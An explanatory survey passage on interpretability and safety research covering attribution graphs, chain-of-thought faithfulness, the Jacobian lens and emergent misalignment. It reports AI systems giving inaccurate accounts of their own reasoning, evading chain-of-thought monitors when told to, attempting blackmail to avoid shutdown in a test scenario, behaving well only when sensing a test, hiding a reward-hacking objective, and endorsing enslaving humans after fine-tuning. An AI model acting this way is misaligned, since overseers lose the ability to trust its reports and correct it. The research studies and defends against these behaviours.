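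Ameisen and colleagues call the "6 plus 9" feature a lookup-table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs an intermediate step like this because a single feature can only add up influences and compare the total with a threshold. A feature that detected sums of 5 directly would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four numbers, so the two pairs of sums have the same combined influence. If both totals in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be as well, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

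The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of particular features in Haiku.

| Features reversed | Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup feature for 6 plus 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Reversing the features for the final 6 left the size path mostly intact, and the answer became 98, which is still in the nineties but ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91. The graph therefore predicted which part of the answer would change but not always what it would change to.

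The graph also suggests that when Haiku's size estimate is too far off, its answer should be wrong by ten but have the right last digit. A user who knew this could check Haiku's sums by estimating them, without checking the last digit.

This may not be the only good description, as with the small networks that fit several explanations. At about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that other language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like the Clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same method.

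### Haiku's description of its own arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had used the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt, including the size estimate, and had no step that carries a 1.

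According to the researchers, Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, while training adjusted its weights until it could add. Nothing in this process makes its explanation match its calculation.

The reply isn't entirely wrong, since Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9. Part of the calculation also sits in error nodes, so the graph can't rule out that some carrying happens there. But if Haiku depended on a carried 1, disrupting the "6 plus 9" feature might have made the answer wrong by ten. Instead, the answers spread over a range of about five. A user can't tell from the conversation that the reply is inaccurate, because it describes a valid method that gives the right answer. Someone who relied on it would also expect the wrong kind of mistake, such as a forgotten carry. Reasoning that a model writes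 out before answering needs its own tests, because the model can use those steps in the calculation.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what Haiku does. The examples are evidence that such mechanisms exist, but not of how common they are.

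Some failures come from the transcoder. The researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A safety team would most want an explanation for unusual text like this, but the transcoder is likely to do worst on it because it learned from ordinary text.

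The corrected copy can also respond to changes differently from the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Predictions about nearby steps in a graph are therefore more reliable than predictions about distant ones.

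Fixing the attention leaves a larger gap, because the graph then can't show why a head attended where it did. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature on the tokens after "B" in the list, not how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues also tried a sentence that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt". The graph linked the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but left out the induction step that finds it. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 consists largely of steps like this, so an attribution graph of the sentence about Mary and John would probably leave out most of it.

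Graphs also include only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer. They are active by default, and the names of famous people suppress them. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, a researcher has to find out why those features were off. Lindsey and colleagues did this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they had to know which comparison to make.

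Even when the method works, a trained person usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, though they can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. Follow-up experiments can take longer. Each graph explains one token, so "rabbit" and "like" needed separate graphs. At that rate, explaining every token of a 200-token answer would take 200 to 400 hours. The researchers conclude that if the present method found no problems in a model, that would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

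### Repeating the work on open models

Anyone can now try the method on some open models. According to its PyPI page, the free Python package *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs from pre-trained transcoders, displays them, and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. The website Neuronpedia offers similar tools, according to Barez and colleagues.

Training the transcoder still takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip. The number of weights in the transcoder grows roughly with the square of the model's depth, so a 40-layer model needs almost four times as many as a 20-layer model of the same width. Barez and colleagues list only three applications since the original papers, which they attribute to the computation required and the difficulty of using the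 graphs. Based on the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, it may become practical to skip the transcoder, although Ameisen and colleagues found features better than individual neurons on every measure they used.

One of the three applications tested the method on a known mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues identified neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, whatever the starting year. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt, and tested the graph's most influential features on about 100 other starting years.

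They found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. Several were active just before larger numbers in ordinary text, and one responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" raised the scores of years above 12 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711. A third, which ranked 14th out of 137, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

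Goodfire considers the result a successful replication, but less clean than the original analysis, and suggests that choosing features from many prompts instead of one might remove the distracting features. The single graph partly explained what GPT-2 does with 1711, but someone with only that graph could easily have missed the rule that works for every year.

### Progress on attention and long outputs

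Ameisen and colleagues proposed explaining attention by splitting a head's score for two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one active at each token. With 235 active features at each token, a single score has about 55,000 pairs, so researchers would need a good way to discard most of them. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restates the company's earlier mathematical framework for transformers in terms of features. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's preliminary results. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed extending transcoders to attention as an open question.

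Progress on long outputs is also limited. Barez and colleagues report that a method that scores the connections between parts of the original model can now find small, faithful circuits for individual requests in everyday language, which lets researchers study more realistic prompts. But the parts are usually whole attention heads and MLPs, which are harder to interpret than features, and a circuit for a complex request does not by itself explain a long reply.

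### From single prompts to general rules

The weights between a transcoder's features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they contain general rules. Ameisen and colleagues could read many of them for addition. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of these sums. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features for answers that end in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8.

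Some of the features found through arithmetic problems also affect Haiku's predictions in other kinds of text. The "6 plus 9" feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume, and Haiku predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

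Outside such narrow areas, the weights are much harder to read. Features that are never active together can have large weights between them, an example of the interference expected from superposition. Researchers can filter out these weights by keeping only pairs of features that are often active together. But this also removes pairs in which one feature consistently switches the other off, which may be important.

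Mechanisms that look the same can also involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the mechanism, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing the graphs feature by feature would therefore underestimate how much the three calculations have in common.

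Addition is also unusual because researchers can check a feature's label on every possible sum. Ameisen and colleagues still made numerous mistakes when they labelled addition features from samples of ordinary text. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable for features connected with refusing requests, because these features come in dozens of slightly different versions and researchers have no complete list of cases to check them against.

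## What a model writes about its reasoning and what it computes

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its mistaken account of its addition after answering, so the account could not have affected the sum. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and this can affect the result. That seems to remove much of the difficulty, because a person can read the steps instead of tracing features.

Reading a model's chain of thought explains its answer only if the text contains the steps that mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a chain of thought as how far its stated steps match the reasoning that produced the answer. Internal reasoning is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes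 again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. A general bias towards answering yes would explain both answers better than either argument does.

### Planted hints

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, tested whether models' written reasoning omits things that influenced their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. The six kinds of hint included a claim that an expert favoured an option and an answer hidden in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

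*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other tests. One study cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or rephrased them. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Another study found that three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models that don't reason at length, but it tested only hints about the user's opinion, on one set of questions. This result is compatible with the low rates in Anthropic's test, since a model can be more faithful than others and still omit most hints.

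### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything about it, so planted hints are a hard test of faithfulness. Longer calculations are different because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps the model can do before producing a token. If a model could do five such steps per token, a 40-step calculation would take eight passes, with at least seven intermediate results in the text.

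Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea to defend chains of thought in 2025. They argued that serious harm would often require complicated reasoning, which a model would have to write down. When they made the harmful part of a task hard enough to need written steps, it was visible in those steps, and models needed considerable help to hide it.

This defence concerns monitorability, which is whether someone reading the chain can detect the behaviour they are looking for. A chain can leave out many influences and still reveal a plan to delete files. Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites evidence that chains can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because they omit key factors, and that monitorability varies sharply between families of models. The defence also weakens as models improve, because a model that can do more steps per token needs to write down fewer of them.

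On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack, the model card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When evaluators instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

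These results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it does so in ordinary use. Other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But the change affects chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI relies on. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says the results reinforce the need for ways to audit models without depending on the chain of thought.

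### The Jacobian lens

One such method, the Jacobian lens, reads a model's activations directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced it. The lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later in the text.

The researchers take the residual stream at a middle layer and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian. They average the tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

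Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the activation at a middle layer is (1, 0). At the final layer, the first number raises the score of "the" and the second raises the score of "spider". The logit lens, an older method, applies the model's last step directly to the middle-layer activation, so it gives "the" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0. But suppose that raising the first number by 1 at the middle layer raises the final numbers by 0.2 and 0.9 on average. The Jacobian lens then gives "the" 0.2 and "spider" 0.9, because it accounts for what the later layers usually do with the activation.

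The average matters because an activation's effect depends on the prompt. The slope of 0.9 might be the average of 2 in one prompt and −0.2 in another. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the activation's general tendency to produce a word.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so an unrestricted combination of these directions could probably match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define "J-space" as the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually up to 25. An activation's J-space part is the closest such combination, and the remainder is outside J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The readouts make little sense in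 the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next token.

### Whether the model uses what the lens shows

A readable list of words could be a by-product, as a readable SAE feature can be, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the directions. In their main intervention, they measured how much of each of two directions an activation contained and swapped the amounts. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged.

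Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in the middle-layer readouts but not in the prompt or the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer to "6". On 50 similar questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

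The researchers tested whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8" by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swapping the concept worked earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has an answer.

They also tested whether the small J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. They built representations of concepts without using the lens, split each into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

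| Test | Share of variation in the J-space part | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen, such as a sport (new item in the top five answers) | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with an unspoken step (new answer ranked first) | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

With the relevant J-space values held fixed, the 5% fell to zero and the 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through J-space. The naming test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lens selects directions that affect what the model writes. The test with an unspoken step is more informative, because the swapped word never appears in the output.

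The contents of J-space also respond to instructions. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared at the top of the readouts. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readouts showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The copied sentence gave no sign of either task. In another test, they added the "lightning" direction while the model read a request to report any thought planted in its activations. The model did not mention lightning until the point in its reply where it was supposed to name the thought.

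A model can use a single direction in several calculations. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, and swaps of number words did worst. Either the model handles small numbers outside J-space, or its directions for them differ from those the lens assigns.

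### What happens outside J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal representations. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts in all these cases, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

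Other information stays out of J-space until a task requires it. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, although no numbers appear in the readouts. When it is asked how many characters a line contains, numbers appear and it answers "46". Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

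They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell nearly to zero with the strongest version of the ablation, and summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those from the unaltered Haiku 4.5.

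On mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to keep in J-space. This fits the defence of chains of thought, since the written steps seem to help produce the answer, at least on these problems. The text still may not record everything else that affects the answer.

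In several experiments, J-space contained content that the model left out of its text. When an auditing program gave Opus 4.5 invented search results, the readouts included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model ignored the results in its reply without explaining why. In another test, the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The readouts showed "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option.

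One test used a fictional company in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The readouts for Sonnet 4.5 included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed about 30 directions related to these concepts, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. In most runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on representing the situation as a test, which makes such tests less reliable for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

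If a model reasons with words it could say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on written reflections about ethical principles, each following an interrupted task. They then tested it, without asking for reflection, on tasks in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related directions raised the fine-tuned model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second test of deception, removing them reversed only part of the improvement.

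### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues take the term "global workspace" from Bernard Baars's 1988 theory of human consciousness. In this theory, specialised processes in the brain work largely separately and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all these processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts a mental image, which a person can describe, with the control of posture, which happens unnoticed.

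Gurnee and colleagues claim that J-space does much of what a workspace does, but not that a transformer has the same architecture as a brain. Their evidence from the weights is that MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-space directions about ten times as much as random directions, and that a few attention heads specialise in copying J-space directions between tokens. Removing the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which the model reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not lower it.

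Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark because it makes their hypothesis testable in a machine. But they point out that J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts, whereas human working memory holds three or four. They also want evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace.

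Further experiments answered part of this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in J-space at any point, with one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 soon appeared, including those the model had not yet read, so the readout seems to represent the category. To test for ignition, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they settled near those for one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still see important differences, such as the model's lack of feedback loops within a single pass, of a body and of lasting memories.

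Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form one connected system. The directions might each influence the model in a different way and have little in common except that the lens found them. It is also unsurprising that the lens finds influential directions, because it identifies directions by their effects on the output. Butlin and his colleagues want to know how information enters J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues have not established.

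Butlin and colleagues also separate access to information from subjective experience, and are highly uncertain whether language models have such experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the results do not settle whether Claude has experiences. Removing J-space made the models' descriptions of both their own and other people's experiences flatter and more mechanical, so the experiment may only show that J-space helps a model write vividly about experience.

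Information that affects a model's answer often doesn't have to pass through J-space, as the Spanish passage and the line breaks show. This matters more for explaining the model's behaviour than the comparison does. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could likewise make a harmful behaviour automatic, leaving no trace of it in the readouts. They have no rule for predicting which tasks will use J-space.

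### Turning activations into sentences

The lens can also miss a concept because it reads out only single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

Other tools describe an activation in full sentences. The simplest inserts the activation into a new prompt and has the model continue the text, and the continuation may describe what the activation contains. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. Both can express relations that a list of words can't. But a model that writes fluent text can also produce a plausible description of something the activation doesn't contain.

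A natural language autoencoder partly checks whether a written description matches the activation it describes. One model, the activation verbaliser, writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. If the description left out most of what the activation contained, the second model could not rebuild it well. The method is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that the middle step is text instead of a list of features.

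A description can contain false claims and still allow an accurate reconstruction. Suppose it says that a text is in French, concerns a court case and has an angry author. If the second model doesn't use the claim about the author's mood, that claim could be false without affecting the reconstruction. The two models could also come to use a phrase as a code for something other than its ordinary meaning. A researcher can look for the first problem by deleting or changing one claim and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. The researcher could then put the altered reconstruction back into the original model to see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

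Researchers can also test interpretability tools on models with a known secret. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readouts even for unrelated questions such as 17 times 23, and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The same test would work for a tool that writes sentences, but success would be weaker evidence about models whose secrets nobody planted. Sentence-writing tools also take much more computation than the lens, which needs only one matrix multiplication per layer before the model's usual last step. Gurnee and colleagues also consider them more likely to invent details.

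## A narrow change in training that altered a whole model's behaviour

Anthropic wanted the ethics training it gave Haiku 4.5 to affect the model's behaviour on other tasks. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the research group Truthful AI and his colleagues reported a case in which training affected behaviour on other tasks unintentionally. They fine-tuned language models, which means training finished models further on a small specialised dataset, to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer goes against the aims for which the developer trained the model.

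### Six thousand coding tasks

The dataset had 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The newer GPT-4.1 had a misaligned answer rate of 50%, according to El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the effect too, but small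 models barely changed.

A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a cutoff that excluded gibberish. The 20% is an average over eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they had produced interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. That figure is a better guide to how often the model misbehaved, though it is still far above zero.

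Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Betley's team suggested that the models had picked up on the apparent intent behind the code, since a person who hides flaws in someone's code, unlike one who supplies them for a class, probably means harm.

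Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found misalignment in the second control. In *Conditional misalignment*, they reworded the test questions to resemble the training requests, adding phrases about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%). The stated reason for the flawed code therefore greatly reduced misalignment, but also hid some of it in GPT-4.1.

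Betley's team found the effect by chance and was surprised by it, according to The Decoder. Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. Asking beforehand was sensible, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it.

### How a change for one task reaches others

Emergent misalignment may be a harmful version of the generalisation in Hinton's family network. A language model uses the same weights to write code and to give advice, so training it on one can change how it does the other.

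A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's score for writing flawed code depends on two adjustable settings. One affects only code, and raising it by 1 adds 1 to the score. The other represents how malicious the speaker is, and raising it by 1 adds 2 to the code score and 1.5 to a separate score for hostile answers. Back-propagation changes each setting in proportion to its effect on the code score, so the malice setting moves twice as far. To raise the code score by 4, training raises the code setting by 0.8 and the malice setting by 1.6. The score for hostile answers then rises by 2.4, although no training example contained hostility.

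Now suppose the user has asked for flawed code for a class, and the request adds 3 of the 4 points. Training has to add only 1 point, so the shared setting rises by 0.4 and the hostility score by 0.6.

Training could in principle have changed the model's behaviour only in the code setting, but there is some evidence that it tends not to. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and others which found that training produces general misalignment more easily than misalignment in one narrow domain. Zhang and colleagues also tried several training schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced a model that learned the advice equally well and stayed clearly better aligned elsewhere.

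### Persona features

The toy calculation assumes that a model has a shared setting for the speaker's character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found something like it in GPT-4o. (This OpenAI team is separate from the group that traced the GPT-2 circuit.) They first showed that the effect did not depend on code, since training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice did so slightly more than absurd advice.

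They then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. For each feature, they measured how much its average activation had risen on 44 test questions. They tested how each of the 1,000 most relevant features affected the model's answers and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several of the others were active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

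The OpenAI team attributes this broad change in behaviour to the many kinds of character a model learns from the text in its original training. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and these characters also behave badly in other ways. Some reasoning models trained to give bad answers wrote in their chains of thought that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

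### Steering as a test of the explanation

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it runs. If the persona explanation is right, turning the toxic persona feature up in the original GPT-4o should make it misaligned, and turning it down in a fine-tuned model should make that model behave better. Wang and colleagues found both effects while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

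This shows that the feature influences the answers. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through the feature, because steering any model with a direction associated with villains' speech would probably make it talk like a villain. Also, no single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate.

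Other groups have found similar directions in other models. Soligo and others subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in several models fine-tuned on different data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered individual features in four open models. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

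Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a stronger test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the direction during fine-tuning to see whether misalignment still developed. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who seemed to be speaking. Directions found this way from four unrelated topics overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

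Blocking these persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. The test therefore can't show that these directions carry the effect from one subject to others, because the model hadn't learned the behaviour that would carry over. The test is also one researcher's work on a single model.

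### Whether the internal signal came first

Wang and colleagues identified persona features by starting from models they already knew to be misaligned and using test questions that brought out the behaviour. Nobody used the features to forecast the original result. In a version of the first step that used only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activation rose the most. Someone reading that list might have become suspicious, but would still have had to work out how the features would affect the model's answers.

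In two cases, the toxic persona feature rose even though the model's answers showed no misalignment on the initial tests. In the first, the team trained models on different mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, whereas misalignment first appeared somewhere between 25% and 75%. This compares models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show that the feature rises before misalignment during a single training run. The second case was a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but in further tests it was more deceptive than a comparison model and more willing to sabotage oversight.

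Nadaf looked for a signal at the first step of training. The first update on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code with an educational reason. The difference was about 7% of the push that both had in common. The first step also predicted fairly well which questions would move furthest over 375 steps. However, an update on ordinary harmless chat pushed the model in the same direction harder than insecure code did, so a developer who relied on this signal would have flagged harmless data. The models' answers didn't show the expected difference either, since the educational versions were misaligned in 4.5 to 8.0% of answers and the insecure ones in 1.8 to 5.2%.

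Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful its answers became afterwards. The harmfulness therefore depended partly on the original model and the question, and partly on other factors such as the fine-tuning data.

Another proposed signal, an abrupt change in the direction of the weights added in fine-tuning, has not held up as well. Earlier work had reported that this change happens around the time misalignment appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately misaligned and re-aligned a 14-billion-parameter model and saw the change in the first round but not in later ones. They concluded that it doesn't consistently track behaviour.

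### Replications and the range of the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, and collected more than a million answers. They counted a model as affected if training on insecure code made it significantly more misaligned than training on secure code. GPT-4o was affected, but only two open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were affected in both of their training runs. Three others were affected in only one run, so the same model and data can give different results by chance.

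Misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, and its misalignment rose sharply only after that. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping before it appeared kept at least 90% of the skill. Early stopping seems to protect less against adversarial prompts, under which an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

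In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Their score is the increase in a behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it rose 40 points out of a possible 80. The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's high score may come from a general loss of ability, and Qwen's low score may reflect an unusual architecture that this kind of fine-tuning changes less.

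They found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. Training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the eight original questions but increased discrimination by 0.18 on the new scale, so the original questions alone would have missed the effect.

### Disagreement over the cause

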